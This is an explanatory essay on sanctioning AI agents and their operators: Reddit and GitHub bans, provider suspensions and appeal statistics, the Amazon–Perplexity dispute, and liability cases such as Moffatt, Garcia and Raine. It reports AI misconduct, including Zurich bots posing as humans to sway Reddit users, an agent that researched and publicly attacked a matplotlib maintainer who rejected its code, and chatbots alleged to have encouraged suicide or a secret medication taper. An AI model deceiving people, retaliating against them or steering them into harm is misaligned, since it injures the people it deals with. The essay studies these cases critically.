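Half of the simulated agents in these games were bad, a far higher share than on most real platforms, and every agent was either good or bad, with nothing in between. Removed agents also could not return. On a real platform, a liar with a score of 0.07 could open a new account and start again at 0.67. The platform could give newcomers a lower score, but then it would ignore honest newcomers as well. Reliability scores, like bans, therefore work best where new accounts are hard to open.

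Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents each rule removed, and did not set out to show that the threat of removal made any agent behave better. Their rules improve a community by changing who is in it. That may be all a platform needs, but removing an agent does not correct it, and it can still cause the same trouble elsewhere.

### The Zurich experiment

In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich faced consequences for what their bots had done, but these had little to do with a ban. To test whether AI could change people's minds, they used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments over about four months in r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The community forbids undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers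 reported that no user ever raised a suspicion that AI had written theirs.

The moderators found out only because the researchers told them in March 2025, after the experiment was over. The moderators complained to the university and told the community in late April. Users were furious. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send formal legal demands. According to a news report reposted on Administrata, Reddit also complained to the university and called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment".

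The bots had already stopped by then, so the ban could not change their behaviour, but the university could still act. Its spokeswoman confirmed to The Washington Post (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaints, the university formally warned the lead researcher and said its committee would review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

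The consequences were well targeted, because they fell on the people who had designed the experiment and on the committee process that had let it through. They also probably discouraged other academics who were considering something similar. But they depended on the researchers having an employer, a professional reputation and a duty to disclose what they had done. A marketing company that ran the same bots would have told nobody and might still be running them.

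Reddit said it had caught many of the accounts on its own, but it missed enough of them for the experiment to finish. Soon afterwards Huffman said Reddit would work with outside services to verify that users were human, and he explained the plan in more detail the following March.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The operator in the matplotlib case had no institution to complain to. Matplotlib is a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. Anyone can read its code and propose changes, and volunteers called maintainers decide which to accept. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, built with OpenClaw, proposed a change on the code-hosting site GitHub. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human contributor who understood the code.

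A rejection like this is an ordinary face-to-face sanction. A human newcomer might have grumbled and tried another project, but the agent researched Shambaugh and published a roughly 1,100-word post on its own blog attacking him for turning it away. Shambaugh describes this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog. According to GitHub activity records, the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in.

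The story spread quickly, and most of the anger fell on the agent because nobody knew who was running it. Before the 59 hours were up, the agent had posted an apology. It made no further attacks, so the criticism may have had some effect. But the original post stayed up, and the agent kept proposing code changes to other projects. The most obvious remedy was for the operator to turn the agent off, but a comment from the agent's account left this out. According to the comment, a boss can warn or dismiss a bad employee, while an operator can do little to an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note".

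The operator eventually came forward anonymously. In a statement that The Shamblog quotes, they described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had given it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and mostly left it alone. When it reported comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without consulting them. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional".

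The agent also had a file of standing instructions, which described it as a "scientific programming God". It was to have strong opinions, not back down when it was right, and not be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines were added. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote some of the combative lines and the agent added others. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The operator's account is unverified, and anyone in that position would have a motive to play down their part.

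A GitHub ban would have removed the agent's account there, but the operator could have opened another. Model providers can also cut off a customer, which might have stopped the agent sooner, but they have to notice a problem first. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator was the only person who could certainly have stopped the agent, but they kept it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

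Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it went quiet on GitHub about a week after the attack. It stopped because the operator, who had seen the public reaction, chose to stop it. The operator was never publicly named, so any embarrassment they felt will not follow them to the next agent they set up. Shambaugh had found clues to where the operator lived and what sort of person they were, but he kept these to himself because he did not want a witch hunt.

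A human also committed a breach in the same story. The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that quoted Shambaugh saying things an AI tool had made up. Within days the site withdrew the article and admitted the mistake, and the reporter apologised under his own name. The site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh thinks the system worked properly here, because readers knew whom to blame and the reporter had a reputation to repair. He wants rules that would make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their operators, with platforms obliged to enforce them.

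He did not want GitHub to delete the agent's account. Its comments and code changes were the best public record of what had happened, and he had used them to work out the 59 hours.

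## What happens when a provider cuts off a user or an operator?

When a model provider closes an operator's account, the operator's agent stops working everywhere, because it needs the model to decide what to do next. A ban from Reddit or GitHub only shuts the agent out of that site. But the operator can often connect the agent to another company's model, and the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was already switching between several. Providers also cut people off for reasons that have little to do with harm to the public, such as using a cheap subscription too heavily.

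### Who has agreed to what

Suppose a small company sells an app that uses Anthropic's Claude to write letters for tenants. To get access, the company accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and its usage policy, which lists prohibited uses. The tenants accept the company's terms, which should be at least as strict as Anthropic's because Anthropic can cut the company off for what tenants do with the app. The company may also need Apple or Google to distribute the app, a cloud host to run it, and a payment firm to collect subscriptions. Each has its own terms and can stop serving the company for breaking them.

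Suppose a company runs an app for tenants on Anthropic's model, and a tenant uses it to threaten a landlord. The tenant has broken the company's terms but probably has no contract with Anthropic, so Anthropic can only press the company to find the tenant and act. If the company does nothing and Anthropic cuts it off, every other tenant loses the app too. The landlord has no contract with either company. He can complain, and may be able to sue for damages, but he cannot make anyone enforce the terms.

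Websites set further terms for agents that visit them on somebody's behalf. X, for example, requires written approval for AI reply bots. Amazon uses a pop-up to tell customers who send certain agents to its store that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", and that customers have agreed to those conditions (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The person who sent the agent is therefore the one in breach, even if they don't know how it works.

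### From a flag to an appeal

Providers look for violations using automated classifiers (programs that score how likely a text or image is to break a rule), human investigators and outside reports. OpenAI described using all three in 2024. Classifiers can check every message but make mistakes, while investigators can check far fewer messages but may notice that twenty accounts belong to the same gang.

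Known material is much easier to find than new material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material (Anthropic, 2026). About 84% came from comparing uploaded files with digital fingerprints of images already known to be abusive. A classifier that looks for new images led to 2,018 reports. Newly written text, such as a rude letter or a scam message, has no such fingerprint to match.

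When Anthropic finds a violation, it may warn the user, suspend them or end their access. A provider can also throttle an account by limiting how many requests it can make, which slows an agent down without stopping it. Warnings and throttling work a little like a rebuke, since they give the user a chance to change their behavior before losing anything important. But providers do not have to start with the mildest penalty, and it would be strange to do so with someone who wants help making a weapon.

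A banned user can appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and that those banned under the usage policy can still export their data. Appeals may not work well when the provider's own system is at fault. OpenAI wrongly suspended many accounts on 5 July 2026 and later said the problem was resolved. A user was still asking to get an account back in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A reply suggested that the appeal might have gone through before the fix, and that any account still suspended probably needed an individual review.

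Bans can also affect people who did nothing wrong. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately* describes recent reports of entire organisations losing access to Claude.

### Millions of bans

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The figures for early 2025 come from an earlier edition of its transparency page, Anthropic (2025), and the blog post repeats the company's count for late 2025.

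| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 3.5 |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The increase could reflect more misuse, more customers, better detection, or bulk account creation. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, and one reason for a ban is creating an account in a country where Claude is not available. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts were used for anything harmful.

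Users also won a larger share of their appeals. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, about 3% of the appeals it received, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, about 11%. If the bans that nobody appealed included mistakes at the same rate, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in those six months. The true figure is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. It could still be well above 42,000, since some people give up and Anthropic may reject good appeals.

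Anthropic gives no estimate of how many violations it misses, so readers can infer almost nothing about reliability from the number of bans. Even if every ban was correct, 11.4 million bans could mean that the company caught 95% of 12 million offending accounts or 10% of 114 million.

A provider could estimate the missing number by having staff review a random sample of unflagged accounts. If they found violations in 2 of every 1,000, and there were 50 million unflagged accounts, the provider would have missed about 100,000. But staff would have to read the private conversations of many innocent people.

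Tips from other companies offer a less intrusive way to check how many abusive users a provider catches. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. If WhatsApp identified 100 such scammers who used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already banned 40 of them, OpenAI's detection rate for that kind of scammer would be roughly 40%. This estimate assumes that the scammers WhatsApp finds are as easy for OpenAI to catch as the rest.

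### What the threat reports add

OpenAI's threat reports give a better idea of what some banned users were doing. The company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing these reports, and October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote some prompts by hand and used an automated chatbot for other conversations. In the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the people behind a set of accounts invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social networks automatically.

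These cases are useful because they show what the people behind the accounts were trying to do. But OpenAI chooses which ones to publish, and it may favor successful investigations because they make better reading than the cases it missed.

### Google and the OpenClaw users

In February 2026 Google cut off paying customers of Antigravity, its AI coding tool, for using it to run OpenClaw, the free agent software that Shambaugh's attacker used. Antigravity gives subscribers access to Google's Gemini models, and some had found that they could use the same login to run their OpenClaw agents on Gemini. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users* reports that Google said this had overwhelmed the service for everyone else. Tech Digest's *Google restricts Gemini users over terms violations linked to third-party tools* quotes a post by Varun Mohan,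 an engineer at Google DeepMind, calling it "malicious usage".

Customers complained that they had received no warning. In *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity for Open Source CLI Users*, a post on Google's forum, one customer asked why the company had not said which tools it allowed before banning people, and objected that it had blocked accounts instead of warning users or limiting their requests. Some users said on social media that they had lost their Google accounts altogether.

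On 27 February Google restored everyone's access. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google also updated its FAQ to name OpenClaw, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code as tools that people may not use with an Antigravity login. Anyone who wants to run such an agent on Gemini can use a paid API key instead.

Customers with an API key usually pay for each token, a short piece of text that companies use to measure usage. A subscription costs the same however much the customer uses it, up to some limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a subscription costs $20 a month and a million tokens cost the provider $1. The provider makes $18 from a person who types questions and uses 2 million tokens in a month, but loses $80 on an agent that runs day and night and uses 100 million.

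Google's rule was therefore mostly about who pays for the computing. An agent that sorts its owner's email breaks the rule if it uses an Antigravity login, while one that pesters strangers complies if its owner has an API key, though it might break some other rule. Google's concern about fairness was reasonable, since a few heavy users were slowing down a service that others had paid for. But a list of banned tools and a limit on requests would probably have solved that problem without locking anyone out.

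### X and Eliza Labs

Eliza Labs makes ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building AI agents. X suspended the accounts of the company and its founder, Shaw Walters, and they sued X in August 2025. MLex (2025) reports that they accused X of demanding that they buy an enterprise licence, which the complaint called "a pretextual barrier designed to exclude nonprofits, small developers, and open-source competitors". CryptoNewz's *Eliza Labs Sues Elon Musk's X Corp, Alleging Monopoly Abuse* puts the alleged price at $50,000 a month.

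According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk's X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025), Eliza Labs also alleged that X obtained technical information from it and then launched copycat products. These are only one side's allegations, but if X did offer to let the accounts stay for $50,000 a month, it can't have been very worried about how they behaved. Still, a platform may reasonably charge companies that build a business on it.

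No court decided whether the allegations were true. The case moved to Texas, where a judge dismissed the antitrust claims in December at Eliza Labs' own request, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025). The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the company cannot bring the same claims again. It may have reached a settlement or given up.

The suspension did not disable ElizaOS. Anyone who had the software could go on building agents with it, including agents that behaved badly.

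### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

A website has trouble enforcing its terms against an agent that looks like an ordinary customer. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Browsers normally send each site a user-agent string, which is short text identifying the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome, and repeated this afterwards. Amazon detected and blocked the Assistant for a time. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity then changed the string to get round the block.

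Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems while the case continued and to destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). An appeals court put the order on hold, then overturned it on 4 August.

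The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) explained that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's own computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about what to do next. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, which means a person or a company, so software cannot be the offender. The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

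Smith's second reason was that if Perplexity were breaking a criminal law, its users might be guilty of helping it. The court doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who shop with an AI agent, and American courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the lower court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents.

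The ruling left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service for users. That sanction would fall on the customer, who agreed to the terms, even though Perplexity decided that the Assistant would not identify itself. If Amazon closed the customer's account, it would lose that customer, and Comet would work as before for everyone else.

The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon tried again to hold Perplexity itself liable, filing an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

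On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of the new complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Smith's opinion covered only the facts before the court, so Perplexity may be at greater legal risk if its assistant works differently on those devices. By then Amazon had been in court for more than a year without a final ruling.

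Blocking an agent is much faster. In September 2026 Amazon asked Meta to stop its new assistant, Muse, from shopping at Amazon, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on Sunday 20 September, after people started using it to shop there that weekend. According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, while Meta had said Muse cannot see passwords. A block does not need a judge's approval, but it works only while Amazon can recognise the agent.

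Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. An agent ignores advertisements and suggestions for other products. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and Perplexity argues that Amazon sued to suppress a rival. The appeals court thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, including its evidence that Comet created security risks. Even so, many people would agree with Amazon that an agent should identify itself as one, and a rule can protect a norm even if it also protects a company's profits.

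### Can a banned operator just go elsewhere?

Many banned operators can probably carry on with another model. LEX18's *Evolution, not revolution* reports that many of the networks in OpenAI's October 2025 report were using ChatGPT alongside other companies' models, including Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports the same of a Chinese influence operator. An operator with accounts at three companies can lose one and immediately continue with the other two, and one who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't need an account.

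How much a ban hurts depends on how good the next-best option is. If a model from the current provider is worth V a month to the operator, the best alternative is worth A, and moving costs m, then over n months the ban costs

n × (V − A) + m

The loss from a ban is the penalty s in the condition p × s > b. Suppose a romance scammer and a software company each get $10,000 a month from the same model. The scammer could get $9,800 a month from another model after spending $300 to switch. The software company does difficult work on which the alternative often fails, so it would get only $6,000 a month and would spend $5,000 rewriting its product. Over six months, the ban would cost the scammer $1,500 and the software company $29,000.

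Real scammers seem closer to the first case. OpenAI found in its October 2025 report that criminals were using AI to speed up old methods, not to gain new abilities, and writing a flirtatious message does not require the strongest model. Someone who needs the strongest model to break into a well-defended computer would lose much more from a ban. Bans may therefore discourage the most demanding misuse more than the most common misuse.

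Some indirect evidence suggests that people value access to particular models. Anthropic lists opening an account in an unsupported country as one of its main reasons for bans, so some people evidently try to get access this way even though they could download an open-weight model. The 398,000 appeals also suggest that many users wanted their accounts back, though an appeal takes only time. Neither fact shows how much people lose when they are banned.

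Losing distribution may hurt more than losing a model. An app that Apple removes from its store loses most of its potential iPhone customers whichever model it runs on. Walters said the dispute with X was hurting Eliza Labs' business, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs files lawsuit against Elon Musk's X*. The fall in the value of a cryptocurrency linked to the company, from $2.4 billion to $100 million that year, is poor evidence about the suspension's effect because similar currencies had crashed too. Eliza Labs turned down the $600,000-a-year licence, perhaps because its place on X was worth less than that to it or because it couldn't afford the fee.

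Providers can make it harder for those they cut off to start again. OpenAI shared information about the Cambodian scammers with other companies and the authorities. In 2026, Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity, partly to enforce its usage policies, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*.

If providers also shared lists of the people they had banned, an operator banned by one company could be banned by the others too. Mistaken bans would spread in the same way, so each of the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned could have shut someone out of every major model until all the other companies had corrected their lists. Sharing lists would not affect the operators of open-weight models.

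## When does someone have to pay for harm an AI did?

A company usually has to pay for harm its AI did if the victim can prove that the company was careless or sold a defective product, and that this caused a kind of loss the law compensates. One tribunal made an airline compensate a passenger its chatbot had misled. In the best-known lawsuits over deaths, the developers have settled or are still contesting the claims.

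An account ban is about the same penalty for the operator whether the agent sent one rude email or emptied a stranger's bank account. Damages rise with the harm, so a company that expects to pay them has a reason to prevent the worst accidents.

### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident, and its developer could cut the chance to 2% by spending $2 million on testing. The expected harm (the probability multiplied by the cost) would fall from $5 million to $1 million, so society would avoid $4 million of expected harm for $2 million. If the developer had to pay for every accident in full, it would do the testing simply to save money.

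Now suppose victims recover only 30% of their losses, because some never sue and others can't prove their case. Testing would reduce the developer's expected payments from $1.5 million to $0.3 million. The developer would spend $2 million to save $1.2 million, so it skips the testing.

In general, a developer that cares only about money takes a precaution if

C < r × (p₀ − p₁) × H

where C is the cost of the precaution, r is the share of losses that victims recover, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident without and with the precaution, and H is the size of the harm. In the example, r has to be above 50%. Weak liability still has some effect, since even at 30% the developer would pay for any equally effective precaution that cost less than $1.2 million. But the developer also has to estimate the probabilities, and it may have little to go on when the agent is new.

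### What a claimant has to prove

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian user who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from it. If the gym sued the company that built the agent, it could try several legal arguments, though the details differ between countries.

| Basis of the claim | What the gym must prove | Main difficulty |
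|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss | Nobody has settled what reasonable care with AI agents involves |
| Strict liability | The company's activity caused the loss | Courts apply it to only a few activities, such as keeping wild animals |
| Product liability | The agent was a defective product, and the defect caused the loss | The gym may have to show that a safer design was possible |
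| Responsibility for an agent's acts | The agent did something wrongful while doing the company's work | In law, an AI system is not an employee or agent |

Under negligence rules, a company that took reasonable care does not have to pay, even if its agent does serious damage. Strict liability makes the company pay regardless of how careful it was. Product liability falls between the two. The claimant must show that the product was defective, but does not always have to show that the company was careless. The product may differ from what the maker intended (a manufacturing defect), have an unsafe design, or lack a warning about a danger.

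Under the rule of responsibility for an agent's acts, an employer pays when its delivery driver hits a cyclist on the job. Kolt explains that under American agency law, the person an agent works for can also be liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising the agent. He suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The gym could then rely on evidence that the company had released the AI agent without limits on what it could do to other people's computers, even if nobody had told it to hack anything.

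### Should a careful developer pay?

Some legal scholars think developers should pay for harm their AI causes even if they were careful, a rule known as strict liability. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes Gabriel Weil's argument that developing the most advanced AI is a dangerous activity in the same class as keeping wild animals, and should carry strict liability.

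Strict liability spares victims from having to find out what tests the developer ran and from bearing the cost of accidents that happen despite good precautions. In the example, $1 million of expected harm remains after the testing. Strict liability would shift that loss from the victims, who would bear it under negligence, to the developer, which would then have a reason to look for further precautions or release the agent more slowly.

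However, negligence can give a company a stronger reason to take a particular precaution. Suppose a developer is liable for any accident if it skips the testing, and never liable if it does the testing. Testing then eliminates all of its expected payments, rather than four-fifths of them as under strict liability. It is therefore worth spending $2 million on testing once victims recover 40% of their losses, rather than the 50% needed under strict liability. Negligence has this advantage only if victims can prove it often enough. If having to prove negligence lowers the recovery rate from 60% to 30%, the developer would do the testing under strict liability but not under negligence.

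The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks liability for carelessness could still push companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

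The usefulness of AI is also an economic argument against strict liability. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, singles out systems whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer. Suppose a diagnostic tool brings total benefits of $10 million a year, of which the developer keeps $3 million as profit, and misdiagnoses cause $4 million of harm. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $1 million a year and withdraw the tool, even though the benefits are more than twice the harm. It could avoid the loss by raising the price, but only if hospitals were willing to pay more.

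Anat Lior, another law professor, argues that courts do not always need to look inside an AI system, contrary to the common claim that AI is too opaque for victims to prove anything. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer from that alone that something was at fault. This argument works well when the mistake is obvious, but it helps less when a chatbot spends months discussing despair with a teenager and the court has to decide how much those conversations contributed to his death.

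Herbosch points out that courts already handle uncertain causes, for example when a patient dies after poor treatment but might have died anyway. He thinks the existing law needs adjusting rather than replacing. He suggests, among other changes, treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That could help claimants considerably, because they would not have to show that a better design existed.

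Kolt is less sure that the old rules fit. Negligence law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm, and he questions whether this suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. A developer could escape paying because its agent did something nobody had thought of, even though such behaviour is one of the main dangers of releasing the agent. Kolt also warns against holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care than general ones. Large developers might stop making specialised agents to avoid it, and leave the work to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety.

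Strict liability seems most justified when an AI system injures outsiders. A driver who chooses a self-driving car can weigh the risks, but a pedestrian cannot, and neither can a hospital patient who doesn't know that software is choosing the treatment.

### What courts have decided so far

The clearest win for a claimant is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada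 had been negligent and ordered it to pay only about C$812, including interest and fees.

A year before the decision, the airline had told Moffatt that it would update the chatbot. His complaint, not the decision, seems to have prompted that promise.

In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any harm. Moffatt had a much easier case, since he had relied on what a company's website said about its own fares and could show exactly what it had cost him.

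*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent lawsuit over a death blamed on a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims and allowed her to argue that the app was a defective product. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the company, its founders and Google agreed on 7 January 2026 to settle her case and four similar ones. They did not disclose the terms, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

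Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot had been defective or had caused the death, and other developers learned little about what they might have to pay. But Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. He died in April 2025, they sued in August, and OpenAI introduced parental controls in September. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a November 2026 survey of lawsuits against OpenAI, reports that the company denies responsibility and blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, but it mentions no verdict.

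| Case | Harm | Latest known stage | Time from harm to that stage | Product change before any judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | November 2022 | Airline ordered to pay, February 2024 | 15 months | Airline promised to update the chatbot after 3 months |
| *Garcia* | February 2024 | Settlement announced, January 2026 | 22 months | Company announced an end to open-ended chats for under-18s after 20 months |
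| *Raine* | April 2025 | No verdict reported, November 2026 | 19 months | OpenAI added parental controls after 5 months |

In all three cases the company changed its product, or promised to, before any court could have ordered it to. The lawsuits may not be the only reason. By the time Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats, it also faced critical press coverage, a federal inquiry into chatbots for children and a new California law. Lawsuits helped create some of that pressure by drawing more scrutiny from parents and lawmakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). A lawsuit can therefore also work as a form of public outcry that a company cannot simply ignore.

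Character.AI gave in more readily to a large company. In 2025 it removed chatbots imitating Disney characters after Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter, without waiting for a lawsuit. Copyright owners have a well-established legal claim and can easily identify their own characters, whereas a grieving parent has to prove what caused a death.

### The newer lawsuits

Many more claims are pending. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They say he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that it alerted nobody. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family wants damages, as well as restrictions on children's access until an independent party has verified that ChatGPT is safe for them. If a court ordered such restrictions,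 OpenAI would have to change how the product works even if paying damages would cost it less.

Habib's lawyers filed two other suits at about the same time for adults who say that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and wrongful death among the claims in the three cases. Lawyers often combine several claims because they do not know which a court will accept.

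Some families want companies to warn people about dangerous users. In lawsuits over one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings, OpenAI told a California federal court that it should not have the same duty as a psychotherapist to warn the authorities about a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If the court agrees, the families would need another basis for claiming that OpenAI owed them a duty of care. If it disagrees, OpenAI might report many more users, including some who pose no danger.

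In another case, a company's own written norms may help the people suing it. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o made a day-by-day plan for reducing the medication and encouraged her not to tell her doctors. They sued OpenAI on 27 October for negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. No court has ruled on these claims.

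IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the complaint relies on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against giving regulated medical advice has less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to set a firm limit but chose not to set one for prescriptions. If arguments like this succeed, companies may make their safety rules stricter or publish vaguer ones.

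OpenAI says the model Wan used, GPT-4o, is no longer available. The company removed it from ChatGPT the day after she died. Acquaintances did not find her body until the day after that, so the removal cannot have been a response to her death.

### New rules in California and Europe

California has ruled out the kind of argument that Air Canada made. Under Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This removes an incentive that Kolt discusses. If people were less liable for agents they controlled less, an operator could reduce its liability by not supervising its agent.

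Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that somebody else was partly to blame. In *Raine*, OpenAI mainly blames the user, not the AI, so a rule like this would not affect its main argument. Some defendants may also argue that nobody could have predicted the harm, instead of arguing that the AI acted by itself, and courts will have to decide how different those arguments are.

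The European Union is making it easier to sue over defective software. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and claimants do not have to show that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, courts can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. The maker can try to rebut that presumption. Makers can also be liable for defects they introduce in later updates, which matters for AI systems because companies change them often.

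The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's. It also exempts free open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the result.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove that a company was at fault, including victims of discrimination. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. Each country's own law still governs claims that require proof of fault.

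Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can also fine companies without waiting for a victim to sue. These are the maximum fines for most companies, and the higher amount applies.

| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned purpose | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly revenue |
| Breaking most other rules | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

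A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million for breaking one of the ordinary rules. Some of those rules, such as the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, turn a social norm into law. The strictest duties, for high-risk uses such as hiring, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Fines go to public budgets, so victims still have to sue for compensation.

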